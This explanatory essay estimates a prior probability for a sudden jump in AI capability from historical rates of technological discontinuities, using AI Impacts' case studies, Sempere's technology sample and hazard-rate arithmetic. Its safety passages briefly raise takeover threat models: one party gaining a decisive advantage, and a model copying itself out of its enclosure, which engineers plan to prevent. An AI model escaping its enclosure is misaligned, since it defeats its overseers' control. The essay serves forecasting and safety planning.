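# From the historical frequency of technological discontinuities to a prior on a sudden jump in AI

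## What a technological discontinuity is and what a prior on one would be

A technological discontinuity is a single advance that pushes some measure of a technology far above its past trend. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, because they released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. Most improvement comes in smaller steps. Researchers who study the future of AI have looked for discontinuities in the history of ships, bridges, telegraphs and other technologies to help estimate how likely one is in AI. They start with a prior, which is the probability they would give a discontinuity in AI if they knew only that AI is a technology and that many people are working to improve it.

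The main attempt to find out how often discontinuities occur is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a set of case studies that AI Impacts, a small research group on the future of AI, extended until 2020. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also from AI Impacts, explains why the answer matters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A sudden jump on the way to AGI makes it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, or for a single deployment of one system to determine a great deal at once. Both outcomes arguably require a large discontinuity, because on a steady trend the leader's rivals would have systems that were only slightly worse. How much planning these outcomes deserve therefore depends on how likely such a discontinuity is.

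A leap would also cut the warning time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, relies on the explicit assumption that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly, without such a leap, as computation, research effort and data grow. If so, engineers can prepare for the next few steps rather than for arbitrarily powerful systems. For example, they can strengthen the enclosure in which a model runs before any model can copy itself out. The plan allows for some surprises if they are rare, limited in size and confined to narrow skills. Less predictable gains require wider safety margins, which at some point become impractical.

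OpenAI has changed its mind on the same question. It writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it once pictured AGI as a discontinuous moment and so treated weak systems with outsized caution, at first withholding its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems and wants to learn from each one in use. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, objects that "continuous" means only that progress stays on the trend one would have extrapolated, though people often take it to mean "slow and gradual". OpenAI itself expects AI to make the world more different from today's than today's is from that of the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. The objection seems right, because even if a leap is unlikely, a steep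 trend could still leave little warning.

### Measuring a leap

A metric is a quantity that tracks how well a technology does something, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day. A trend is a curve that someone draws through the metric's past values and extends to predict later ones. A discontinuity is progress that arrives earlier than the trend predicts, and its size is how many years early it arrives.

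AI Impacts gives a small example. A metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, which the old trend would have needed 100 years to produce. Five years have actually gone by, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For a linear trend the general rule is:

size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past gain per year − years elapsed

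The subtraction at the end keeps late progress from counting as a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* points out that a metric may stand still for a century and then make up the whole expected gain at once. The formula gives such a jump a size of zero.

Dividing by the past rate matters more. If the metric had been rising by 20 units a year, the same leap to 800 would have been worth 10 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of only 5 years. The faster a metric has been rising, the larger a jump must be to count as a given number of years of progress, and AI has been improving fast. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of capability, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. A ten-year discontinuity on that index would be a sudden gain of 140 points above trend. The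 gain from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to its o3 in April 2025 was about 10 points. A leap worth two or three years of such progress might well overwhelm the people responsible for safety, yet it would be far too small to count as a discontinuity in the historical research.

That threshold is ten years of progress. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it amounts to between 10 and 100 years of progress and large if it amounts to more, so the 95-year example falls just short of large. A discontinuity is robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. This judgment is subjective, but some check like it is necessary because new points can easily miss the trend line when data are sparse or noisy. The group also requires at least two earlier points to measure a discontinuity, because a single point doesn't give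 a rate of progress.

*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) measures advances differently, by setting a threshold on the gain itself, on a logarithmic scale. At one such threshold, 49 of 63 episodes of substantial advance lasted a single year. Discontinuities can still be rare, because a technology can advance entirely in bursts without ever getting ahead of its own trend. It would do so if it stood still for nine years in every ten and caught up in the tenth.

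### The choice of curve

So far the trend has been given, but in practice an analyst has to choose it. Suppose an analyst reads the history of the 600-unit metric as growth of a third of a percent a year, which is also 2 units a year at 600. The jump to 800 then shrinks from 95 years to about 81. AI Impacts' rule is to treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and not to search for curves that fit better.

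With the size of ships, that rule decides the result. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) follows the largest class of Royal Navy warship from 1637 to 1876. On a trend that is linear until 1804 and exponential afterwards, the record for tonnage jumped ahead by ten years or more on eleven occasions. The biggest jump was 77 years, for HMS Warrior in 1860, one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls. But if one plots 1 divided by the cube of tonnage against the date, the points lie roughly on a straight line. That corresponds to the curve

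tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants. This is a hyperbola: it grows faster and faster and reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case about 1869. Measured against it, no warship in the series is as much as ten years early.

| Series | Linear or exponential trend | Hyperbolic trend |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Navy ships, tonnage | 11 jumps, the largest 77 years | none over 10 years, the largest 9 |
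| Royal Navy ships, displacement (weight) | 6 jumps, the largest 59 years | none over 10 years |
| SS Great Eastern, tonnage | 416 years | 11 years |
| SS Great Eastern, displacement | 407 years | 13 years |

The Great Eastern, a passenger ship launched in 1858, had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat, and nobody built a longer ship for more than forty years. It was 11 years ahead of the hyperbolic trend, the most possible for a ship launched that year, because the trend predicts ships of any size by 1869. The same limit explains Warrior's 9 years.

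The hyperbola removes a jump even thirty years before it reaches infinity in 1869. HMS Queen, launched in 1839, was 41 years ahead of the exponential trend but less than ten years ahead of the hyperbolic one. The hyperbola does describe the ships better, but its shape is visible only in the whole series, and a naval planner in 1800 would have had no reason to choose it. Grace (2020), the project's first-named author, wrote only that the ships seemed to grow this way "for some reason". The trend must also have failed by 1869, because no ship can be infinitely large.

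The same ambiguity affects larger questions. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that world economic output over the past 10,000 years fits a hyperbola. One can call that history continuous because it follows a single curve, or discontinuous because the industrial revolution was sudden on a scale of millennia. Two people may therefore agree on all future data about AI and still disagree about whether a discontinuity occurred, if one expected a hyperbola and the other an exponential.

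### Which metrics count

When the first Xootr scooter left the factory, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one. The past rate of progress was zero, so the formula divides by zero and the advance comes out as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts excludes these first moves because every metric that starts at zero has one, and they would far outnumber the breaks in existing progress that the group wants to study.

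The group sets aside some other metrics as uninteresting. Some are contrived to contain a jump, and some measure things that nobody is trying to improve, such as the group's example of the number of eight-foot unicorns made of marshmallow. Others are needlessly narrow. Miles per dollar will be more erratic for one brand of scooter than for scooters in general, and more erratic for scooters than for all means of transport.

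Excluding first moves is reasonable, but it leaves out something many people mean by a leap. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats the Wright brothers' aeroplane as a clear case of discontinuity, because heavier-than-air flight went from impossible to possible in a short time with few useful stages in between. Under AI Impacts' rules, the number of working aeroplanes does not count, so the aeroplane is a discontinuity only if it abruptly improved something with a longer record, such as the speed of travel. AI Impacts defends this by arguing that an important invention will affect some broader measure that already had a history. For AGI, that measure might be the ability to turn resources into profit.

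In AI, a poor choice of metric can also hide a sudden jump. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model compresses text after the first stage of its training. AI companies could use this metric to set common limits on progress. But it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A breakthrough in that stage could transform the finished systems without changing the loss curve.

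### From a frequency to a prior

Once someone has chosen the metrics and curves and counted the leaps, they can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to apply that count to a new case. The rule is easiest to follow in odds, with a house as an example.

A surveyor wants to know whether a house has a hidden leak. In her files, 5 out of every 100 houses of that age had one. Those houses are her reference class, the past cases she treats as comparable, and 5 percent is the base rate. If she adopts it as her probability before she looks at this particular house, it is also her prior. In odds it is 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. She then finds a damp patch on the ceiling. She knows that 60 percent of leaking houses have such a patch, and so do 10 percent of sound ones. The patch is thus six times as probable if the house leaks as if it does not, and six is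 the likelihood ratio. The rule is a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1 ÷ 19) × 6 = 6 ÷ 19

Odds of 6 to 19 are 6 chances in 25, so her probability of a leak has gone from 5 percent to 24 percent.

Her answer depends on which files she opened. If she had compared the house with others on the same street, where 20 in 100 leaked, she would have started from odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by six for the same damp patch would have given 6 to 4, or 60 percent. If her reference class consists of houses with damp ceilings, the base rate already includes that evidence, and multiplying by six would count the patch twice.

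AI Impacts proposes using the frequency of past discontinuities as a baseline for AI, then adjusting it for evidence particular to AI. The group regards the base rate of large discontinuities as extremely low and finds the arguments that AI is special unconvincing, though it calls the question open. In other words, it starts with low prior odds of a large discontinuity and assigns those arguments a likelihood ratio not far from one.

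### Four events under one name

Writers on AI use "jump", or a similar word, for four different events.

The least dramatic kind of jump is a leap in one AI metric. AI Impacts illustrates its definition with the playing strength of the best chess programs, which in 2007 moved a little over five years ahead of trend. Among hundreds of tests, a few will show such leaps. These may not matter much, because a system that suddenly excels at one skill may still lack the others that a practical task requires.

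Google DeepMind's assumption rules out a model that is far better across the board than one would expect from its inputs of computation, data and research effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expressly does not rule out a jump relative to calendar time, and says there is a significant chance of a large, discontinuous one if AI systems take over AI research. In that case, research effort would have risen sharply and capability would have followed it along the usual curve. The Great Eastern may be a similar case. AI Impacts attributes the ship's size to some combination of new technology and poor financial decisions. Investors willing to lose enough money can get centuries ahead of the historical trend, and a chart of size against money spent might show a much smaller break.

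*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines the software version of a self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up while the stock of computing hardware and human labour stays fixed. AI Impacts does not strictly count this as a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the one before, although it could look much like one. Such a process could produce a fast takeoff, a passage from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI in months or less, without any single leap. The older terms "slow" and "fast" obscure this. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains that AI is more capable at every date in the "slow" scenario, because progress picks up sooner. The forecaster Tom Davidson prefers to estimate how long it takes to get from AI that could do 20 percent of jobs to AI that could do all of them.

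Each of these events needs its own prior. AI Impacts counted leaps in single metrics relative to calendar time, so its frequency applies most directly to a leap of that kind in AI. A Google DeepMind paper cites the same frequency as support for smoothness relative to inputs, but that inference is safe only if effort in the historical cases grew smoothly too. The term "AI jump" is best kept for a large discontinuity in a broad measure of AI capability. Such a jump should be less probable than a leap in a narrow test, because a broad measure averages over many skills that rarely leap together. The count offers very little guidance on a self-sustaining acceleration, because progress can accelerate without limit and still have no discontinuity. A forecaster could, without contradiction, give an AI jump a probability of 1 percent and a fast takeoff 50 percent if they expect small steps in very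 quick succession.

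## How often large jumps have been found

To find discontinuities, researchers at AI Impacts thought of candidates, searched online and, in 2015, offered a bounty for suggestions. For each candidate, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, they chose one or more metrics, preferring those with usable data, and measured how many years ahead of the previous trend each new point was. By April 2020 they had studied 38 trends in 21 areas, including the height of buildings and deaths from syphilis, and had found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more.

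| | All | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The project's summary, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end. The difference hardly matters, because the 12 trends with large jumps are about 32 percent of either total.

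Ten events produced the 14 large robust discontinuities, since one event can break several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times, for three measures of record height that were identical in ancient Egypt. The Great Eastern counts twice, for tonnage and displacement, and so does the first non-stop Atlantic flight, for passengers and military payloads. The 38 trends therefore provide fewer than 38 independent observations. Nine of the 21 areas, or 43 percent, had a large robust discontinuity, although three of those nine concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

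| Event | Year | What it improved | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
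| Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 for military payloads |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
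| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

### Leaps and smooth trends

The George Washington Bridge is the simplest case to check. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) notes that the record span of a suspension bridge grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, a gain that would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

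The gap is much wider for nuclear weapons. Grace reports that over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half as effective as the same weight of TNT to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as effective. The figure of 7,000 years is based on an exponential trend, with the power of explosives doubling about every five centuries. On a linear trend fitted to the same data, the jump would equal about three million years of progress. There may have been no jump in effectiveness per dollar. The Manhattan Project, which built the weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear explosives were cheaper for the same effect, though its evidence on cost was weak.

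Before 1858 the fastest way to send a message from London to New York was by ship, which took about nine days. The first telegraph cable carried 98 words in 16 hours. At that speed a 140-character message, the length AI Impacts used for its metric, would take roughly four hours, but the ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Korzekwa has pointed out that the cable improved latency, the delay before a signal arrives, more than ten-million-fold. The cable was thus a leap of two thousand years' progress for a 140-character message, a far larger leap in latency, and no progress at all for long messages. It failed after about a month. The second cable, eight years later, was so much faster that the first leap is almost invisible on a chart of both.

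AI Impacts found no discontinuity of even ten years in telecommunications as a whole between 1840 and 2015, a period that runs from the telegraph to optical fibre. It tracked the highest bandwidth-distance product achieved, which is the rate at which a line carries information multiplied by the length of the line. The total capacity of transatlantic cables also grew smoothly from 1956 to 2018.

Penicillin is a less expected case, and it shows that an invention can deserve its fame without causing a jump in the obvious statistic. The researchers chose syphilis because penicillin had transformed its treatment, yet neither cases nor deaths in the United States fell discontinuously. Grace explains that the fastest fall in deaths began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use, and that the drug it replaced worked about as well but was much more unpleasant to take.

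The researchers excluded 25 of the 39 large discontinuities because they did not judge them robust. The Eiffel Tower is not among the ten events, even though it was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in record height, further than nuclear weapons were ahead of theirs. For more than four thousand years before the tower, nobody had built anything more than 20 percent taller than the tallest pyramid. When past progress is close to zero, almost any advance equals thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. The cotton data contain two apparent leaps of over a thousand years each, in 1747 and 1788, but these may only reflect missing information about what other early gins could do. Grace made these judgments herself and expects some errors, but she would be surprised if a more careful study changed the list of ten by more than three events.

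### Four frequencies from the same data

AI Impacts published raw counts of discontinuities and several rates. The rates range from 0.02 percent to 14 percent because they have different denominators.

The average trend had 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, or one every thousand years. Among trends with at least one, the average was 0.002 a year. The researchers calculated a rate for each trend and then averaged the rates, leaving out cases where they had examined only a single development. They also pooled the years of all the trends, which gave a rate of about 0.0002 a year, or one discontinuity every 5,000 years.

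The first figure is five times the second. To see how this can happen, suppose there were only two trends, one with 500 years of records and the other with 9,500, and that each contained one discontinuity. Their separate rates are 0.2 percent and about 0.01 percent a year:

average of the rates = (1/500 + 1/9,500) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.1 percent a year

pooled rate = 2 ÷ 10,000 = 0.02 percent a year

The average gives each trend the same weight, however short it is, while pooling gives each year the same weight, so the longest records dominate the pooled rate. Records of building height go back more than eleven thousand years, while many other trends begin after 1800. AI Impacts warns that the pooled rate depends heavily on how many thousands of poorly documented early years one includes. Most of the discontinuities came after 1800, so the average is probably the better guide to a modern technology, though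 Grace notes that better records may partly explain this pattern.

AI Impacts doesn't specify which discontinuities the pooled rate counts, but they are most likely the large robust ones. At one per 5,000 years, those 14 imply 70,000 years of records. All 88 discontinuities would imply 440,000 years, or more than 11,000 years for the average trend, which is far too long.

The other two frequencies are shares of data points and of progress, rather than rates over time. On average, 1.4 percent of the new data points in a trend were large robust discontinuities, or 4.9 percent in trends that had any. These discontinuities contributed 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend, and 38 percent in trends that had any. On a logarithmic scale, which measures progress in multiples rather than units, the 14 percent becomes 16 percent.

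The share of progress is so much higher than the yearly rate because each large discontinuity produces a lot of progress in almost no time. Grace interprets the 14 percent as the chance that a technology reached a given level of performance through such a jump. The prior for a large jump in AI next year should therefore be very different from the prior for AI jumping past a particular level of ability.

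### The effect of choosing suspicious trends

All these figures come from trends that somebody suspected of containing a leap, so applying them to all technologies would likely overstate how common leaps are. AI Impacts says that it did not select arbitrary trends, and it calls its result a loose upper bound on how often discontinuities occur in similar technologies.

The 32 percent figure is the share of suspicious trends in which the researchers found a large discontinuity during the period they could examine. It isn't strictly a ceiling on the chance that a technology will have one at some point in its whole history. The researchers followed many trends for only part of their history, and may have missed discontinuities outside that period. For image recognition, they had results from a single annual contest between 2010 and 2012. Poor data can also hide a real leap or keep it from counting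 as robust.

It is hard to tell how much the selection inflated the count. Many of the suggested discontinuities turned out to be smooth, and Grace at first took the shortage of good candidates as a sign that discontinuities were rare. The team later found many where it hadn't been looking for them, so she concluded that they were more common than she had thought and that the team had not been very good at seeking them out. If she is right, the inflation may be modest. But the team studied features of products, such as the size of ships, more than any other kind of metric, and these had the most discontinuities. Grace treats this as some evidence that the search did favour trends with jumps.

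A sample chosen without regard to leaps would settle the matter, and Grace listed it among the questions still to answer.

### A sample of fifty technologies

Six months later the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology. The list's editors probably weren't thinking about discontinuities, although they may have favoured famous inventions and those of the English-speaking world. Sempere read about each technology, usually in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether its history contained a discontinuity and how big it was.

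He found a discontinuity in 19 technologies, a possible one in 13 and probably none in 18. Of the 32 definite or possible cases, he rated 12 as big, 9 as medium and 11 as small. The big ones were aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, the automobile, the transistor and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. These 12 make up 24 percent of the 50 technologies. Even if every verdict were correct and the sample perfectly random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 38 percent because of chance in the sampling.

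Sempere fitted no trends, because he wanted to include leaps that AI Impacts had to ignore for lack of usable data. His "big" therefore doesn't mean over a hundred years of progress. To make the two counts comparable, he assumed that a third of his 12 big cases would pass AI Impacts' test for a large robust discontinuity, which gave 4 in 50, or 8 percent. He took the one-third share from AI Impacts' figure of 32 percent, so the 8 percent is not an independent check on that project.

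He thought the true prior was between 8 and 24 percent, and he also calculated a yearly rate. An updated version of the data, *Techprior database broad vs specific categories* (Sempere, 2020), gives the date of the first big discontinuity in each of the 12 technologies. The earliest is printing, in 1450, and the other eleven fall between 1850 and 1984.

The verdicts depend on one person's judgment, and the reasons Sempere recorded vary a good deal. Of the 12 entries rated big, only the one for rockets gives figures from before and after the leap. A new kind of nozzle raised efficiency from 2 to 64 percent. Aviation qualifies as big because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them", and spaceflight because the space race began. Glass is rated only medium, though its entry describes a bottle-blowing machine that raised daily output per worker ninefold. Six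 men and boys had made 2,880 bottles in a day, and the machine made 17,280 in 24 hours with two men on each 12-hour shift.

Some of the big cases would not count as discontinuities under AI Impacts' definition. Radar qualifies as a big case because it developed extremely fast during the Second World War, but Sempere acknowledges that it went through several versions, each better than the last, which looks more like rapid progress in small steps. The polymerase chain reaction qualifies because it was a revolutionary new technology, but that makes it a first move unless it also abruptly improved an older measure, such as the cost of copying DNA.

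Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities led him to find too many. He may also have missed some. He noted that he knew little about chromatography or bladed weapons, and that he was particularly unsure about oscilloscopes. He listed all three as probably having no discontinuity, perhaps only because the short articles he read didn't mention one.

### The printing press and the transistor

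Sempere's main complaint about AI Impacts was that its test of robustness excluded real discontinuities, such as the printing press, for lack of good data.

AI Impacts looked for a discontinuity from the printing press in two measures. The first was the number of books produced in Western Europe, with a data point every 50 or 100 years from 600 to 1800. This series had five discontinuities, four of them large, and the last two came after the press. Grace did not judge them robust. She argues that it is not surprising for a noisy series with one point per century to sometimes have a point a century ahead of the trend, and that the discontinuity at the time of the press was not much larger than others in nearby centuries. The second measure was the price of books in England. It fell sharply after the press arrived, but a similar fall had occurred not long before, apparently when paper replaced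 parchment.

The rate of growth clearly increased. AI Impacts estimates that book production had been doubling every 104 years, and every 43 years afterwards.

Both sides can be right, because whether printing caused a leap is a different question from whether the surviving data show one. A printer could make copies far faster than a scribe, and a good annual record of the cost of copying a page might well show a leap, but AI Impacts had no such record. Its count leaves out any discontinuity that the surviving data cannot confirm, which biases the frequency downwards. The alternative is to infer a leap from an invention's importance, which can be unreliable, as the case of penicillin shows.

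Sempere's explanation for the leap in printing has held up less well than his verdict. He suggested that printing was developed for Chinese, with its thousands of characters, and became suddenly efficient when Europeans applied it to a small alphabet. He repeated this in the comments on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a debate about whether AI progress will be smooth. A reader objected that European and Chinese printers had almost certainly had no contact. Gutenberg's most important innovation, a way of casting many identical metal letters from a mould, had no Chinese precedent, and European printers also had cheap paper from water-powered mills. Sempere then marked his explanation as probably wrong.

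Other readers disputed the transistor, the only one of the 12 big cases that Sempere had coded as a "maybe". He had in mind the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made integrated circuits practical. One reader pointed out that the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and that their advantage in size took decades of further work. Another cited data from the economist William Nordhaus showing that computations per dollar grew at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. Sempere replied that the MOSFET was much better for miniaturisation, even if it was worse at first. That describes a new technology gradually overtaking an old one, which seems not to be a discontinuity. Dropping the transistor would lower his rate from 24 to 22 percent.

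### How the two counts fit together

An AI Impacts researcher who commented on Sempere's estimate thought 8 percent was reasonable but perhaps too high. The researcher described the project's method as a funnel. People bring only some technologies to the team's attention, and after a little research the team keeps the strong candidates. It then collects data and keeps those with more than ten years of unexpected progress. Finally, it keeps those whose discontinuities are large and don't depend heavily on the method.

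The 32 percent is the share of strong candidates that reach the end of the funnel. Sempere's 24 percent is roughly the share of all technologies that become strong candidates in the first place. His estimate is the product of the two:

0.24 × 0.32 ≈ 0.08

The researcher could test the second number because AI Impacts had already investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies. Sempere had rated seven of these as big and the eighth as a possible medium case. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Without the possible medium case, the rate is three in seven, or 43 percent, which would raise the estimate from 8 to about 10 percent.

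Sempere replied that eight cases were too few for such a correction. If the true rate were 32 percent, a sample of eight would contain two discontinuities 28 percent of the time and three 27 percent of the time. He took the result as a sign that his estimate was in the right range. Even that conclusion may be too strong, since three in eight is compatible with any true rate from about 9 to 76 percent.

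The researcher gave a lower estimate because some of the 50 categories are much broader than others. Robotics, for example, contains many separate technologies, while condoms are a single product. A broad category will often contain a discontinuity somewhere even if discontinuities are rare in each of its parts, so the rate for a single technology should be well below the rate for categories. AI may be a broad category like robotics, in which case the higher rate applies, but that rate includes leaps of little consequence. The researcher was not concerned about a sudden advance in diagnosing cancer, but found one in predicting geopolitics more worrying.

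Sempere thought breadth might also have the opposite effect, because a leap in one part of a large field moves the whole field much less. He then sorted his 50 technologies into 21 broad and 29 narrower ones and compared them.

| Size of discontinuity | Broad categories | Narrower categories |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 24% | 24% |
| Medium | 29% | 10% |
| Small | 14% | 28% |
| None | 33% | 38% |

Big discontinuities were about equally common in both groups, at 5 out of 21 and 7 out of 29. Medium ones were more common in the broad categories, which Sempere took as partial support for the researcher's hypothesis. But the groups were so small that chance could easily hide a real difference of 20 percentage points in the rate of big discontinuities. The comparison also relied on Sempere's own judgment of which fields were broad. He classed aluminium as broad and spaceflight as narrower.

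## Turning a frequency into a probability

The published rates are chances per year, per data point or per technology. A forecaster usually wants something else, such as the chance of a large jump in AI within the next ten years. The simplest conversion uses a hazard, h, which is the probability of a jump in a given year if none has happened yet. The chance of a year without a jump is 1 − h, and the chance of n such years in a row is (1 − h)^n, so

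chance of at least one jump in n years = 1 − (1 − h)^n

The same formula applies to floods. The US Geological Survey, in *Floods*, defines a 100-year flood as one with a 1 percent chance of occurring in any given year. A house that such a flood would reach has a 26 percent chance of being flooded at least once in 30 years and a 63 percent chance in a century. When the annual chance and the number of years are both small, multiplying them gives a close approximation. For example, a 0.1 percent chance each year for ten years comes to almost exactly 1 percent.

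The formula assumes that the hazard is the same every year and that each year is independent of the last. Both assumptions are doubtful for technology. Most discontinuities in the AI Impacts data came after 1800, so the hazard may have risen. Grace also found that 15 of 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate at some point, and that in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Someone who has just seen a jump should therefore expect more fast progress, but the formula gives the following year the same hazard as any other.

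### Technologies that are prone to jumps

Perhaps only some technologies jump at all. Sempere's estimate has this form. A share q of technologies will have a large robust discontinuity at some point, and only these carry a hazard:

chance of a jump in n years = q × [1 − (1 − h)^n]

He set q at roughly 10 percent, rounding up from 4 in 50, and h at about 1 percent a year. Together they give 0.1 percent for the first year, the same as the average rate in the AI Impacts data. Over longer periods, the two-stage formula gives lower probabilities than a flat 0.1 percent a year, because it can never exceed q. The two give 6 and 10 percent over a century, and 10 and 63 percent over a thousand years.

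A quiet past is also stronger evidence in the two-stage model. Suppose AI has had no large jump in the 70 years since the field began in 1956. A prone technology would have a 49 percent chance (0.99^70) of going that long without a jump, while any other technology would be certain to have none. The odds that AI is prone therefore fall from 1:9 to about 1:18, and the chance of a jump in the coming year falls by about half, to 0.05 percent.

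The counts from AI Impacts offer a rough test of whether some technologies are especially prone to discontinuities. If the 14 large robust discontinuities had fallen on the 38 trends at random, about 12 trends would have had at least one and about 2 would have had two or more, which matches the actual counts of 12 and 2. If the full set of 88 discontinuities had fallen at random, only about four trends would have had none, but 18 had none. Some trends are clearly more erratic than others at the ten-year threshold, though long or noisy records could produce the same pattern. The large robust discontinuities show no sign of a prone class, but 14 are too few to rule one out.

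### Eleven waiting times

Sempere got his 1 percent from the time that technologies took to jump. He first averaged the years from the earliest mention of each technology to its first big discontinuity. The result was 1,055 years, or about 0.1 percent a year. He thought this wait was too long to be useful, because technologies such as printing and aviation have histories of a thousand years or more. So he left out printing and started the clock in 1750, his date for the beginning of the Industrial Revolution, or at the start of the technology if that came later. Radar's clock, for example, starts in 1887. The eleven remaining waits, in years, were

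13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163

The times for the eleven cases add up to 969 years, so the average is 88 years and the hazard is 1 ÷ 88, or 1.1 percent a year. With so few cases, a true hazard anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.9 percent a year would be consistent with the data.

The starting date affects the answer. Petroleum's wait is 100 years because the count starts in 1750 and its discontinuity came in 1850. Starting in 1700 would add 50 years to its wait and to that of every other old technology. Sempere also warned that a technology may need some minimum time after its invention before a discontinuity can occur. The spread of the waits is some evidence for this, since their standard deviation is only 54 years, while a constant hazard would make it close to their average of 88 years.

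A larger problem is that the average includes only technologies that have already jumped. It is like estimating life expectancy from the members of a school class who have already died. The standard remedy is to divide the number of jumps by all the years of waiting, including the years of technologies that are still waiting. Sempere's list had 38 technologies without a big discontinuity. If each had waited from 1750 to 2020, they would add 10,260 years:

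h = 11 ÷ (969 + 10,260) ≈ 0.1 percent a year

Many of the technologies began later than 1750, so the true figure is higher. If the average period were half as long, it would be 0.18 percent. The chance of a big discontinuity in a randomly chosen technology is therefore roughly 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year, even by Sempere's fairly generous standard of "big".

Sempere applies his 1 percent only to the prone share, which avoids most of this error. But both of his numbers leave out prone technologies that have not jumped yet, so q is too low and h is too high. Over a short window, only the product of q and h matters, so the two errors partly cancel.

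### Ten years under each rate

| Published rate | Exposure in ten years | Chance of a large robust jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% a year, pooling the years of all trends | 10 years | 0.2% |
| 0.1% a year, averaging the rates of trends | 10 years | 1% |
| 1% a year for the 10% of technologies that are prone | 10 years | 1% |
| 1.4% per new record | 10 records | 13% |
| 1.4% per new record | 50 records | about 50% |

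A record here is a new data point in a trend. The historical rates agree with each other well enough, although the last two rows look incompatible with the others. A trend with a 0.1 percent chance of a discontinuity per year and a 1.4 percent chance per record has a new record about once every 14 years. Ten years contain less than one record on average, so the per-year and per-record rates both give a 1 percent chance over the decade. The estimates become much larger only when someone applies a per-record rate from slow trends to a metric with a new record every ten weeks, or about fifty in a decade.

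That is a mistake, because more frequent records also mean smaller steps. Suppose a metric rises by 2 units a year, so that a 100-year jump is 200 units above trend. With one record every 14 years, the usual step is 28 units, and the jump is about seven times that. With one every ten weeks, the usual step is 0.4 units, and the same jump is about 500 times that. The historical frequency of jumps seven times the usual step is weak evidence about the frequency of jumps 500 times the usual step. If someone measured the metric daily, the formula would make a large jump within ten years practically certain, even though the technology hadn't changed.

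Steps also shrink because records become harder to beat. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied 1,731 speedrunning world records and 1,552 improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021. Speedrunning is the sport of finishing a video game as fast as possible. On their fitted curves, the tenth improvement is typically about a ninth as large as the first in speedrunning and about a quarter as large on the benchmarks.

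Individual improvements vary widely around these curves. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that about one in 50 benchmark improvements is ten times the size of recent ones. This 2 percent rate is close to the 1.4 percent in the table, but it is for a much smaller event. On a benchmark with a new record every ten weeks, an improvement that large equals about two years of progress. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this kind of statistical evidence as suggestive and highly limited.

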